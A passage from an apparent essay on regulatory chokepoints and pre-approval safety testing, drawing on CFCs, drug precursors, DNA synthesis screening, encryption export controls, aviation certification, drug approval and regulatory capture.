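Some people evaded the controls on CFCs. In the 1990s smugglers brought the gases into the United States from countries that could still make them. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported in *Nature* that annual emissions of CFC-11, one of the main CFCs, had risen by about 13,000 tonnes since 2012, although reported production was close to zero. Another team traced much of the increase to eastern China, and by 2019 global emissions had fallen back. Because CFC-11 stays in the air for decades and has no natural source, a few monitoring stations could reveal illegal production that no inspector had found, though this took about six years.

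Carbon dioxide is much harder to control. The world emits about 38 billion tonnes of it a year from fossil fuels and cement. The sources include more than a billion vehicles and a vast number of boilers, furnaces and power stations, too many for any agency to license individually.

The number of sources can't be the whole explanation, though, because fossil fuels also come from relatively few suppliers. The Carbon Majors database traces 80 percent of the carbon dioxide that fossil fuels and cement emitted between 2016 and 2022 to 57 companies and states. A government could easily administer a rule at mines, wells and ports, and some carbon taxes work roughly that way. The larger difference is that fossil fuels are harder to replace than CFCs. DuPont and its competitors could make replacements for CFCs and expected to profit from them, and CFCs were a small part of any country's economy. Replacing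 coal, oil and gas is expensive because it means rebuilding much of what uses them.

### Closing two suppliers of methamphetamine ingredients

Makers of illegal drugs need legal chemicals, including *precursors*, which become part of the finished drug. In the 1990s, the main precursors for methamphetamine were ephedrine and pseudoephedrine, which drug companies also used in ordinary medicines.

American officials first tightened the rules on ephedrine. Sales of pseudoephedrine then boomed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Illegal Drug Makers Buying Up Sinus Pills From Stores*. In mid-1995 the Drug Enforcement Administration shut down two large suppliers, which may have provided more than half of the precursors American methamphetamine makers used.

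Dobkin and Nicosia (2009), in *The War on Drugs*, found that the price of methamphetamine then tripled and its purity fell from 90 percent to 20 percent. Hospital admissions related to amphetamines fell by 50 percent and admissions for treatment by 35 percent. Use among people under arrest fell by 55 percent. Felony arrests for methamphetamine also halved, but they found no sign of a substantial fall in property crime or violence.

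The effect was mostly temporary. The price returned to its old level within four months, and purity, admissions and arrests approached their old levels within eighteen months. The two suppliers were easy to replace because any firm with access to the tablets could take over.

Later laws moved the control to shops by limiting how much each customer could buy. Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg (2013), in *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?*, compared states that introduced such limits at different times and estimated that the limits cut the number of methamphetamine laboratories by 36 percent. They found no evidence that people used less of the drug. Imports from Mexico could replace what the laboratories had made. WAMC's *Mexican Ice Replaces Home-Cooked Meth in U.S* (2007) reports that seizures of laboratories fell by 55 percent in Missouri and 88 percent in Nebraska after a federal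 law took effect, and that the remaining makers sent people from shop to shop to buy the legal limit in each. Fewer home laboratories mean fewer fires and poisoned houses, so the laws probably did some good even if consumption didn't change.

The effect in 1995 was temporary, which is fairly typical, though some controls have worked for longer. *Does Regulating Drug Precursors Affect Illicit Drug Markets?* (Giommoni, Stuart Jepsen and Murray, 2025) reviewed 26 studies of 37 interventions. Fourteen worked, for between a few months and seven years. The other 23 didn't, because they covered chemicals that producers weren't using, concentrated on small operations, or led suppliers to switch to new sources and routes. Most of the evidence concerns methamphetamine in the United States, and in seven of the studies something else could easily have caused the change.

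Newer synthetic drugs may be even harder to control, partly because their makers can choose from many precursors (Midgette and Reuter, 2024). A list of controlled chemicals for these drugs can be out of date soon after officials publish it.

### DNA made to order

Many biologists buy synthetic DNA from companies that make it to order from a sequence they send. Most use it for ordinary research, but somebody could try to use it to make a dangerous virus. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) recounts that scientists made poliovirus from synthetic DNA in 2002, and that private developers had written software for checking orders within a few years. A company that "screens" compares each order with a list of worrying sequences and checks who the customer is.

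DNA synthesis looks like a good chokepoint because laboratories far outnumber suppliers and a supplier sees every order, but for years screening was voluntary. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, promise to screen, and the group has long estimated that they have about 80 percent of the world's gene-synthesis capacity. The share of companies that screen may differ, and a dangerous customer needs only one that doesn't. There doesn't seem to be a reliable current count of those that do. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, set a goal that more than 80 percent of providers should screen both orders and customers by 2030, so they presumably think the share is lower now.

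In June 2026, scientists and former White House officials called for mandatory screening in GEN's *Open Letter* (2026). The White House issued a narrower policy on 5 November, which applies only to recipients of federal money for life-science research and takes full effect in October 2027. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* sets out the main requirements. Grant recipients must buy from certified suppliers, who must verify their customers, report suspicious orders, keep records for at least eight years, and screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of DNA). The National Institute of Standards and Technology will test the screening systems. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution.

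That penalty is serious for a university but doesn't affect a company that takes no federal money. Suppliers that sell only to private customers therefore have little reason to pay for screening. Two bills in Congress could extend screening to the whole American market.

*Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that foreign suppliers may follow American rules to keep American customers. Britain, the European Union and New Zealand are also working on screening. The American market has less influence here than in aviation, because a small DNA company can survive on sales elsewhere, whereas an airliner maker mostly can't.

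Laboratories can increasingly make DNA themselves with benchtop machines instead of ordering it from a company that might refuse. The Arms Control Association's *Regulatory Gaps in Benchtop Nucleic Acid Synthesis Create Biosecurity Vulnerabilities* warned in 2025 that existing rules didn't deal adequately with these machines.

The November policy tries to move the chokepoint from companies that make DNA to companies that make the machines that produce it. New machines must run only jobs that a verified screening system has authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. But the policy doesn't cover the many machines that laboratories already own. It encourages manufacturers to buy back or replace these machines but doesn't require them to, as the public health researcher Gigi Gronvall points out in a Chinese summary of *Science*'s reporting, 王's *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (2026). She also notes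 that people can alter pathogens without making DNA from scratch.

Legal control is therefore tightening while its technical basis weakens. The Federation of American Scientists' *Securing Cell-Free Biomanufacturing as a Strategic National Capability* (2026) argues that regulators lack the information and enforcement capacity to keep up. If most machines have yet to be sold, a rule on manufacturers could work well for years. It will work much less well if laboratories keep their old machines or if unregulated manufacturers appear abroad.

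### How the United States lost control of encryption

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Until the 1970s it was almost entirely the work of governments. Then banks and computer companies began to need it, and in 1976 Stanford researchers Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published a method that let strangers communicate securely without first meeting to exchange a secret key.

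The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, worried that its targets would use such methods. It failed to persuade the National Science Foundation to stop funding the research. It also warned an engineering society that a conference on the subject would break arms export rules, and the publicity led to congressional hearings. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) credits the agency with then changing its approach and reaching an understanding with academics about limited review of their work. The understanding broke down as commercial demand grew.

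The main control was on exports. Americans could use and sell any encryption at home, but the government classed strong encryption as a munition, so companies needed a licence to send it abroad. By the early 1990s they could easily get approval only for weak versions, typically with 40-bit keys. A 40-bit key has 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, possible values. In 1997 a graduate student, Ian Goldberg, found one such key in three and a half hours by testing values on about 250 university computers. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible values, so a 128-bit key would have taken him 2⁸⁸ times as long.

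Strong encryption spread abroad anyway. In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released a free program called PGP ("Pretty Good Privacy"), and copies soon reached other countries over the internet. The federal government investigated him for about three years and dropped the case in 1996 without charges. The export rules didn't cover printed books, so in 1997 PGP's supporters published a new version's source code, the instructions programmers write, in more than 6,000 pages. Volunteers in Europe scanned the pages and turned them back into a working program.

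The government also tried to make strong encryption acceptable by keeping copies of the keys. In 1993 it proposed the Clipper chip, which would have let officials with legal authority decode conversations. Few people wanted to buy a security product if the government had a key to it.

Several people challenged the licensing rules in court as a violation of free speech. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program, and the government told him he would need a licence. A federal judge in California held in 1996 that source code is speech and that the licensing scheme unlawfully restrained it. An appeals panel agreed by two to one in May 1999. The appeals court then withdrew that ruling so that more judges could rehear the case, but the government changed the rules before they did. Another judge rejected a similar challenge from Phil Karn, an engineer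 whom the government allowed to export a book of encryption code but not a disk with the same code. In April 2000 a different appeals court, ruling in a case brought by the law professor Peter Junger, also held that the constitution protects source code, but no appeals court finally struck down the controls.

Commercial pressure was probably at least as important. In 1996 a committee of the National Academies concluded that the benefits of wider encryption outweighed the drawbacks. There was also some evidence that American software companies were losing sales to foreign competitors. In a 1999 survey, researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. Refusing a licence to an American company no longer kept encryption from foreign customers, because they could buy it elsewhere.

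The government relaxed its export controls on encryption in stages. In late 1996 it moved commercial encryption off the munitions list and let companies export 56-bit products if they promised to develop a system for recovering keys. In January 2000 it let companies export retail products of any strength to most of the world after a single technical review.

Vermeer thinks the controls very likely limited the global spread of strong encryption, although the determined users who most worried the government could still get it. The controls also did lasting damage to security. Programmers built weak "export-grade" options into common standards, and some remained in 2015, when researchers showed that attackers could force secure websites to use them.

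### Why one copy is enough

Someone who steals uranium gets only the amount they take, while someone who copies a program gets all of it and leaves the owner's copy intact. Further copies cost almost nothing to make. If everyone who has a copy gives one to a new person each day, a single copy becomes more than a thousand in ten days and more than a million in twenty.

A licence to sell such a product works only if nobody leaks the first copy. Suppose each of *n* holders has an independent 1 percent chance of leaking it in a given year. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is about 10 percent for ten holders, 63 percent for 100 and 99 percent for 500. An inspectorate that kept 99 percent of restaurants or mines compliant would be doing very well, but at the same compliance rate, a secret shared by 500 firms would almost certainly leak within a year.

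After a leak, a new supplier can start at almost no cost. Officials can arrest a distributor, but that doesn't reduce the supply, because everyone else keeps their copies. The licence then restrains mainly the companies that have something to lose, though that can still matter. In the 1990s, most computer users outside the United States used whatever encryption came with their American browser, and its maker obeyed the export rules.

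### What slows copying down

Someone who has a copy may still be unable to use it. The sociologist Harry Collins studied British laboratories that were trying to build a new kind of laser in the early 1970s, and found that none succeeded from published descriptions alone. Those that did succeed had all been in personal contact with people who had already built one. Collins attributed this to *tacit knowledge*, skill that people have but can't fully write down. Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued in 1995 that designing nuclear weapons also depends on tacit knowledge, so the weapons would become partly "uninvented" if a generation of designers retired without training successors.

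The need for tacit skill also slowed the spread of encryption, even though anybody could get the software. In 1999 Alma Whitten and Doug Tygar gave twelve people 90 minutes to sign and encrypt an email with PGP 5.0, the version that volunteers had scanned from books, and only a third of them succeeded.

That protection lasted until someone built the skill into an easier product. In 2016 WhatsApp finished switching on strong encryption for its billion or so users, who didn't have to learn anything to use it. A benchtop DNA machine similarly does some of the skilled work that a laboratory once had to buy from a specialist.

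Equipment is a more durable obstacle. The basic physics of the atomic bomb has been public for decades, but a country still needs an enrichment plant or a reactor to build one. A copied file may also be of little use without scarce hardware, as is the case with the largest AI models.

Secrecy delays copying only until the secret gets out. The United States tried to keep nearly everything about the atomic bomb secret, but Soviet spies had already learned a great deal, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949, four years after the first American test. The United States gave away the most valuable secret, that a bomb could work at all, as soon as it used one. BlueDot Impact's compilation describes secrecy and denial as "waning assets", because countries industrialise and information spreads.

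Tacit skill and secrecy often slow the spread of a technology by years, even after it has been published. But they usually protect it only until enough people have learned it or somebody has packaged it for others to use.

### How long a chokepoint lasts

A chokepoint lasts until people who want to avoid it can afford a way round, whether through a substitute, a new supplier or a copy. If the way round costs *C* today, its cost halves every *h* years, and someone would pay up to *W* for it, the chokepoint holds against that person for about

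*h* × log₂(*C/W*) years

Suppose getting around a chokepoint costs $100 million, a buyer is willing to pay $1 million, and the cost halves every two years. The chokepoint will stop that buyer for about 13 years, or less than seven if the cost halves every year. At either rate, a buyer willing to pay $100 million, such as a government, can get around it immediately. If the initial cost were ten times higher, the chokepoint would stop the first buyer for less than seven additional years when the cost halves every two years, and just over three when it halves every year.

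Real costs don't fall this smoothly, and controls can affect how fast they fall. American export rules gave foreign companies a reason to write their own encryption, and the shortage of ephedrine led drug makers to seek pseudoephedrine. But the cost of enriching uranium has fallen slowly enough for controls on fissile material to work against terrorists and most small states for eighty years, though not against North Korea.

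A temporary chokepoint can still be worth having if the government uses the time well. Limits on CFCs gave manufacturers time to develop and sell replacements, after which most users had little reason to buy CFCs illegally. Closing two chemical suppliers in 1995 did not reduce demand for methamphetamine, and prices stayed high for only four months.

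## Whether safety can be tested before a product is approved

A regulator that controls a chokepoint still has to decide which products to let through. To decide well, it needs evidence of how safe each product will be in use, and this evidence is much easier to get in some industries than in others.

### Three kinds of safety rule

*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) compares three kinds of rule that a regulator can write. A technology-based rule tells firms what equipment or methods to use, as when a building code requires sprinklers. A performance-based rule sets a required result, such as a limit on chimney emissions, and lets each firm decide how to achieve it. A management-based rule requires a firm to study its own hazards, write a plan to control them and, usually, follow the plan.

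In their framework, the best choice depends on how cheaply the government can measure the harm a firm produces and how alike firms are across the industry and over time. The government doesn't always have to observe the harm directly. For example, it can work out a power station's carbon dioxide emissions from the fuel it burns.

| | Harm is cheap to measure | Harm is expensive to measure |
|---|---|---|
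| Firms are alike and their technology is stable | Performance or technology rule | Technology rule |
| Firms differ or their technology keeps changing | Performance rule | Management rule |

Suppose two factories must each cut their emissions by 100 tonnes. A filter would cost each factory $1 million, but one of them could make the same cut by changing its fuel for $200,000. A rule that requires filters would cost the two firms $2 million, while a limit on emissions would cost them $1.2 million. The limit is better if the government can measure emissions cheaply. If it can't, nobody can enforce the limit, but an inspector can still check for a filter. Requiring filters works as long as the same filter suits every factory and doesn't soon become obsolete.

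When firms differ and the harm they cause is hard to measure, the regulator doesn't know what equipment to require and can't check the results. The firms know their own processes better, so a management-based rule requires them to do the analysis.

Even a cheap measurement can mislead if it doesn't reflect real use. Volkswagen programmed about 11 million diesel cars to recognise the official laboratory test and fully control their emissions only while it was running. On the road, some emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. The deception became public in 2015, after researchers measured the cars' exhaust during ordinary driving.

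Rare disasters are even harder to test for. *Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead, 2004) points out that a regulator can monitor a chimney's emissions continuously but has to predict a nuclear accident. A rule that forbids explosions isn't much use if the regulator can't detect a violation until an explosion happens.

### Food and chemical plants

Meat inspectors traditionally looked at, touched and smelled carcasses, which doesn't reveal bacteria. Laboratory tests do, but fresh meat sometimes has to leave the plant before the results come back. In 1996 the US Department of Agriculture therefore introduced a management-based rule for meat and poultry plants, under a system called Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points.

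Each plant has to list what could go wrong at every stage and find the "critical control points" where it can prevent or reduce the danger. It sets a limit for each point, monitors the point, and decides in advance what to do when the limit isn't met. For a plant that cooks ham, the oven might be one. The plan would specify the minimum temperature, who records it, and what happens to an undercooked batch.

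Chemical plants have a similar rule. In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed more than 2,000 people. In 1992 OSHA began requiring American firms that hold large amounts of dangerous chemicals to analyse each process for possible accidents. Firms must also write procedures for normal operation and emergencies, certify them every year and audit their compliance every three years. The rule covered more than 25,000 sites when Coglianese and Lazer wrote, far too many for OSHA to analyse itself.

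A government can turn a management-based rule into a licence by requiring firms to have their plans approved before they operate. Canada did this for fish processors. In the United States, the FDA, which had fewer resources for the job, reviewed the plans only during inspections.

The early results were encouraging but hard to interpret. After the meat rule took effect, USDA found Salmonella in its samples about 10 to 60 percent less often, depending on the product. Illness from seven major food-borne bacteria fell by 23 percent between 1996 and 2001. Damage claims in the chemical industry fell by 40 percent between 1987 and 1997. Coglianese and Lazer acknowledge that none of these comparisons controls for other causes. OSHA's rule came halfway through the period covered by the chemical industry figure, and USDA introduced limits on Salmonella, a performance rule, at the same time as the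 plans.

Meat and poultry plants' safety plans were often poor. USDA reviewed 47 plants in depth in 2000 and 2001 and found significant violations at 44, mostly because the firms hadn't finished analysing their hazards. USDA inspectors were in the plants every day, but few had the training to judge a plan's design. Two of the agency's largest offices expected to need up to five more years to review all the plans in their areas.

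Firms may also have a reason not to look for hazards. Suppose a safety study has a 10 percent chance of finding an improvement that would save the firm $1 million. The study is worth $100,000 on average, so the firm will do it if it costs less than that. Now suppose there is also a 10 percent chance that the study will reveal a danger that the regulator will make the firm spend $2 million to fix. The study's average value falls to minus $100,000, so the firm is better off not doing it. A regulator that makes firms pay for the hazards they find therefore also has to require them to search, and has to be able to tell a thorough search from a token one.

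### Why approval suits a drug

A drug regulator can measure a product's main effects before anyone sells it. Every tablet of an approved drug contains the same dose of the same ingredient. The maker seeks approval for a stated use, such as lowering blood pressure in adults, and doctors can measure whether the drug works. Researchers can also run a controlled trial, giving the drug to one randomly chosen group and a dummy treatment to another. Any difference between the groups too large to be chance must come from the drug.

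Pfizer and BioNTech tested their Covid-19 vaccine this way in 2020, on about 43,000 people. By the main analysis, 162 people who received the dummy injection had fallen ill with Covid-19, compared with eight who received the vaccine. The groups were the same size, so the vaccine had prevented about 1 − 8/162, or 95 percent, of cases. The companies got this result within four months because Covid-19 was so common at the time.

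A trial of that size is much less informative about rare side effects.

### The rule of three

Suppose a product has a chance *p* of failing in each trial. The chance that it gets through *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If that is less than 5 percent for some value of *p*, a clean record is good evidence that the true rate is lower. The boundary is where (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3, and because ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small,

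*p* ≈ 3/*n*

If a side effect doesn't appear in any of 20,000 vaccinated people, we can be 95 percent confident only that it affects fewer than about 1 in 6,700, a calculation statisticians call the rule of three. Showing with the same confidence that a side effect is rarer than one in a million would take 3 million volunteers without a single case. In April 2021 American officials paused the use of Johnson & Johnson's vaccine after six cases of a dangerous clotting disorder among about 6.8 million doses.

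Aircraft have to meet a much stricter standard. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), a guide for airliner manufacturers, says that any system failure that would kill several people should happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains where the number comes from. If the aim is less than one accident in 10 million hours, and a large aircraft has about 100 ways to fail fatally, each can cause no more than one accident in a billion hours.

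By the rule of three, a maker would need 3 billion hours of failure-free flying to show this directly. The world's airlines would take almost 39 years to fly that much, at 2025's rate of 38.7 million flights a year and two hours a flight. A test programme of 5,000 hours without a failure shows only that failures happen less than once in about 1,700 hours.

Manufacturers avoid this problem by testing parts separately and calculating how often they would fail together. Showing that a pump fails less than once in 100,000 hours takes 300,000 hours of testing, which 100 pumps can complete in about four months. If an aircraft has two such pumps and needs only one, the chance that both fail in the same hour is 1/100,000 × 1/100,000, or one in 10 billion. The FAA also doesn't allow a design in which a single failure could be catastrophic, however unlikely that failure seems.

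The multiplication is valid only if the pumps fail independently. Suppose 1 percent of pump failures have a cause that disables both, such as contaminated fluid. The pumps will then fail together about once in 10 million hours, a thousand times as often as calculated. Aircraft designers separate duplicate systems for this reason, but they can't remove every shared cause. In January 2009 a flock of geese disabled both engines of an airliner leaving New York, and the pilots had to land it in the Hudson River.

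The calculation also depends on engineers recognising how serious a failure would be. Boeing rated an unwanted activation of the 737 MAX's automatic nose-down system in normal flight as "major", two grades below catastrophic, partly because it expected pilots to correct the problem quickly. It therefore let the system rely on a single sensor. Two crashes followed, killing 346 people. The FAA now says calculating the probability of crew errors isn't feasible, so makers have to check by other means that pilots will notice a failure and respond in time.

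### Why the method is weak for software

Two identical pumps usually wear out at different times, but two copies of a program contain the same mistakes and will fail on the same inputs. Designers can instead ask separate teams to write different versions and have the versions vote on each answer. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli, examines whether this solves the problem.

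Suppose a system runs three versions of a program, each of which gives a wrong answer once in a million runs, and the system fails when at least two are wrong in the same run. If their mistakes are independent, the chance of failure in any run is about 3 × (1/1,000,000)², or three in a trillion. At one run per second, the system would fail about once in 93 million hours. If the mistakes aren't independent, Butler and Finelli calculate that the chance of a failure in a single hour could be as high as about 1 percent.

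Separately written versions of a program seem unlikely to fail independently. John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 such versions on a million inputs and found that they failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Different programmers presumably find the same parts of a problem difficult.

Engineers could try to measure how often the versions fail together, but for a very reliable system this takes as long as testing the whole system. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, the system would probably run for 100 years without a joint failure. An engineer who then assumed that the versions failed independently would think the system about 300 times safer than it was. Finding and fixing the faults is also too slow. For one experimental program, Butler and Finelli estimated that the last fault that mattered would take about 340,000 years of running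 to appear.

Slow systems are an exception. If a program receives only one input a day in use, but engineers can test ten inputs a second, they could demonstrate the same reliability in about 16 months. This doesn't help with flight controls, which receive many inputs every second.

Littlewood also concluded in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that science can justify only fairly modest claims about a program's reliability. Unlike testing, a mathematical proof can show that a program meets its specification for every possible input, but the specification may still be wrong.

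The FAA accepts that it may be impossible to test a complex system in every state. It lets makers use "development assurance" instead, a set procedure for writing down what the system must do, checking those requirements, and verifying that the design meets them. The procedure is stricter where a failure would be more dangerous. Development assurance is closer to a management-based rule than to a test of performance, even though it is part of approving a product.

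### Why airliners are safe anyway

Airliners are about as safe as the certification calculations predict, which is surprising if the calculations are unreliable. Downer (2017) argues in *The Aviation Paradox* that the real evidence for a new airliner's safety is the record of earlier aircraft. Manufacturers change their designs slowly and learn from each accident, so a new airliner is similar enough to its predecessors for that record to be a good guide. For example, manufacturers adopted electronic flight controls and composite materials only after air forces had used them for decades.

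Downer's main counterexample is Concorde, the supersonic airliner, which shared much less with earlier designs. It made only about 50,000 flights between 1976 and 2003 and had one fatal crash, a rate of 20 per million flights, compared with 1.11 for the second-generation jets that flew at the same time. But with only one crash, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.5 to 111 per million, so Concorde may have been no more dangerous than its contemporaries. Downer's argument is stronger as a claim that no one could know much about Concorde's safety than as a claim that it was dangerous.

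He thinks the same is true of nuclear reactors, which are too few and too varied to build up a comparable record. To show that a reactor has a serious accident less than once in 10,000 years of operation, a regulator would need more than 70 years without an accident, even if all of the world's little over 400 power reactors had the same design. A nuclear regulator can therefore find every operator and inspect it constantly, and still have much weaker evidence of safety than an aviation regulator has.

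### Approving first and withdrawing later

A regulator that will learn more once a product is in use doesn't have to be certain before approving it. *Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2018) models the approval decision. In the model, a product is either good or bad for society, and nobody knows which. As evidence comes in, the regulator becomes more or less confident that the product is good. Before approval the evidence comes from tests, which cost money, and afterwards it comes from use, which is free but does harm if the product is bad.

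Under the best policy, testers give up if confidence falls below one cut-off, and the regulator approves the product when confidence rises above a second and withdraws it if confidence later falls below a third.

A simpler example shows how much the option to withdraw a product can matter. Suppose a product would be sold for ten years. If it is good, society gains $100 million a year, or $1 billion in total. If it is bad, society loses $300 million a year until someone withdraws it.

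| If the product is bad | Total loss | Approve if the chance that it is good is above |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can withdraw it | $3 billion | 75% |
| The regulator withdraws it after five years | $1.5 billion | 60% |
| The regulator withdraws it after one year | $300 million | 23% |
| The same, but the recall costs $500 million | $800 million | 44% |

(This ignores interest, and assumes the regulator can't ask for more tests before it decides.)

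*Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control* (Ottaviani and Wickelgren, 2024) studies a problem similar to the one in the last row. A competition authority may learn that a merger was harmful only after the companies have combined, when separating them is expensive. The paper works out when the authority should commit in advance not to reconsider its decision. For software that people have already copied, the first row may be the realistic one.

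Firms complicate the choice because they usually run the tests and pay for them. In the model of Henry and colleagues, a firm earns the same profit from a bad product as from a good one, so without regulation or lawsuits it would start selling at once and never stop. Even if the regulator controls approval and withdrawal, the firm decides how long to keep testing. When a product would do little good for anyone else, the firm tests doubtful products for too long in the hope of approval, and the threat of liability discourages this. When others would benefit a lot, as with many medicines, the firm gives up too early, so the regulator should lower its standards somewhat and protect the firm from lawsuits.

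They suggest that actual regulation roughly follows this pattern, with drugs facing strict trials but few lawsuits, and aircraft facing lenient approval but serious liability. The match seems loose, because certifying the 737 MAX took five years, which isn't obviously lenient, and in 2007 the drug company Merck agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle lawsuits over one painkiller, Vioxx.

### How harm comes to light

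A regulator can withdraw a product early only if someone notices the harm and connects it to the product. After an airliner crashes, people know within hours which model it was, and investigators can usually recover the wreckage and flight recorders. The FAA grounded MD-11s four days after the Louisville crash.

The painkiller Vioxx, which the FDA approved in 1999, raised the risk of a heart attack. Many older people have heart attacks anyway, so a doctor whose patient had one had little reason to blame the drug. Merck sold it for more than five years before withdrawing it in 2004, after a controlled trial made the danger clear. FDA scientist David Graham and his colleagues later estimated that Vioxx had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

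Suppose a drug gives one user in 1,000 a disease that nobody otherwise gets. Among 3,000 users, there is a 95 percent chance of at least one case, and a single case is enough to raise suspicion. If ten people in every 1,000 get the disease anyway, a drug that does the same amount of harm raises the rate from 10 to 11. Researchers would then have to compare about 84,000 users with 84,000 similar people before the difference stood out from chance (by two standard errors).

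Testing is also a poor guide to harm that people cause on purpose. The rule of three assumes that the trials resemble future use. If one key in a billion opens a lock, visitors will almost never open it by accident, but a burglar who works out the shape of that key can open it every time. A clean record is also less reassuring, because perhaps nobody has tried yet, or a successful attacker has hidden the attack. The four airliners that hijackers seized in September 2001 had all passed certification. Regulators then required stronger cockpit doors, and in 2015 a Germanwings co-pilot used one to lock out his captain and deliberately crashed the aircraft, killing 150 people.

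### Products that change after approval

Test results and safety records apply to the version that produced them. Suppose 10,000 devices run the same software around the clock. In a month they accumulate 7.3 million hours, so a month without a failure shows that failures happen less than once in about 2.4 million hours. If the maker replaces the software every month, the evidence never gets stronger than that, unless the old version's record is also evidence about the new one. With weekly updates, a week without a failure shows only that failures happen less than once in about 560,000 hours.

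How much of the old record still applies depends on what changed, and in software that is hard to judge because a small change can have large effects. In July 2024, a faulty data file in a routine update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, and approval of the previous day's version would not have prevented it.

Requiring a new application for every change would be safer in one way but would delay repairs. For some medical software, the FDA lets a maker describe future changes, and how it will test them, in its original application. Once the agency has approved that plan, the maker can carry out those changes without applying again. This works for changes the maker can foresee. It also moves the regime towards management-based regulation, because the FDA has to trust the maker to follow its plan.

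Products with open-ended uses are also hard to test before approval, and general-purpose AI models are an extreme case. By the rule of three, it takes 3,000 trials without a failure to show that a product fails less than once in 1,000 uses. If the product has 1,000 quite different uses, showing this for each of them takes 3 million trials, and customers may later find uses that the trials didn't cover.

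Even when a drug is approved for one use, American doctors may prescribe it for another. Radley, Finkelstein and Stafford estimated in 2006 that about a fifth of prescriptions for common drugs were for unapproved uses, mostly with little or no scientific support. Patients still needed a doctor's prescription. When customers can put a product to a new use without asking anyone, a regulator that approves it only for stated uses has little control over the rest. It may then do better to supervise the firm continuously, as bank examiners do.

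## What regulators lose when firms are few

Continuous supervision is easiest in an industry with few firms, because the regulator can assign a team of examiners to each one. But a regulator that oversees only two or three companies comes to depend on them. Most of the people who understand the product work for those companies, and the country may be unable to do without their products.

### Borrowing the firm's experts

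Regulators that lack expertise often rely on *delegation*, in which the regulated firm's own staff carry out official checks. The FAA has done this for more than 50 years. Under a programme it created in 2005, it authorises a company, which then appoints employees to act on the FAA's behalf. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), an investigation by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, reports that in 2018 four American manufacturers approved about 94 percent of the certification work on their own aircraft.

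Boeing had about 1,500 of these employees. The FAA office overseeing them had 45 people, including 24 engineers, of whom only six were senior. If the engineers had divided the 1,500 equally and spent an hour a week on each, each engineer would have spent more than 60 hours a week on oversight alone.

Delegation can work well because a system's designers usually know more about it than a visiting official does. American airlines had only one passenger death between 2010 and 2018, while the FAA was delegating heavily. The weakness is that the firm pays and supervises the people who check it. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 percent of the designated employees who responded said they had felt "undue pressure". A whistleblower told the Senate Commerce Committee that he was responsible both for getting GE engines ready to pass and for testing them for the FAA.

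Before 2005, Boeing engineers with delegated authority dealt regularly with a contact at the FAA. A new programme then put Boeing managers between them. This saved the FAA time but made it less likely to hear about concerns the managers didn't share.

### Why a few firms lobby well

Suppose a safety rule would cost an industry $900 million and is worth $1.2 billion to 300 million people, or $4 each. If the industry has three equal firms, each stands to lose $300 million, so any one of them would gain by spending $50 million to stop the rule, even if the others paid nothing. If the industry has 3,000 equal firms, each stands to lose only $300,000 and would rather let the others pay for the lobbying. Few people will campaign for $4, so the public is even harder to organise.

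Mancur Olson made this argument in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). George Stigler applied similar reasoning to regulators in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He argued that industries generally obtain regulation and shape it for their own benefit, and that control over the entry of competitors is among the things they want most. The result is *regulatory capture*, in which a regulator comes to serve the firms it regulates instead of the public.

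Firms can lobby more easily when there are few of them, but large groups can lobby too. Occupational licensing, one of Stigler's examples, benefits thousands of small practitioners, who can organise through a trade association. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss warned in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014) that scholars diagnose capture too readily. An agency that sides with a firm may be short of staff, or may believe what the firm told it.

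### When a regulator can't afford to close a firm

The threat of losing a valuable licence can deter a firm even if the chance of revocation is small. But there may be no chance at all if closing the firm would hurt the public more than the violation does.

Suppose an industry has *N* equal firms, each of which could increase its output by a share *k*. If the regulator closes one, the others can replace a share (*N* − 1)*k* of what it made. Suppose that if nobody replaced that output, the public would lose $10 for every $1 of harm the closure prevents. When *k* is 10 percent and there are two firms, the remaining firm can replace only a tenth of the lost output, so the public loses $9 for every $1 of harm prevented. With five firms it loses $6. The public breaks even at ten firms, and closure clearly makes sense only when there are more than ten. The firms can work this out too, so in an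 industry of two they have little reason to fear that the regulator will revoke their licenses.

The American infant formula market shows how much harm losing one supplier can do. Abbott had roughly 40 percent of that market when it recalled several products and closed a Michigan factory in February 2022, after some infants who had drunk its formula became ill. Inspectors found dangerous bacteria in the factory, though Abbott disputed that its formula had caused the illnesses. Parents across the country soon faced empty shelves. The government flew in formula from abroad, the FDA relaxed its rules on imports, and Abbott began restarting the factory in June under a court-approved agreement.

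### What Boeing told the FAA about the 737 MAX

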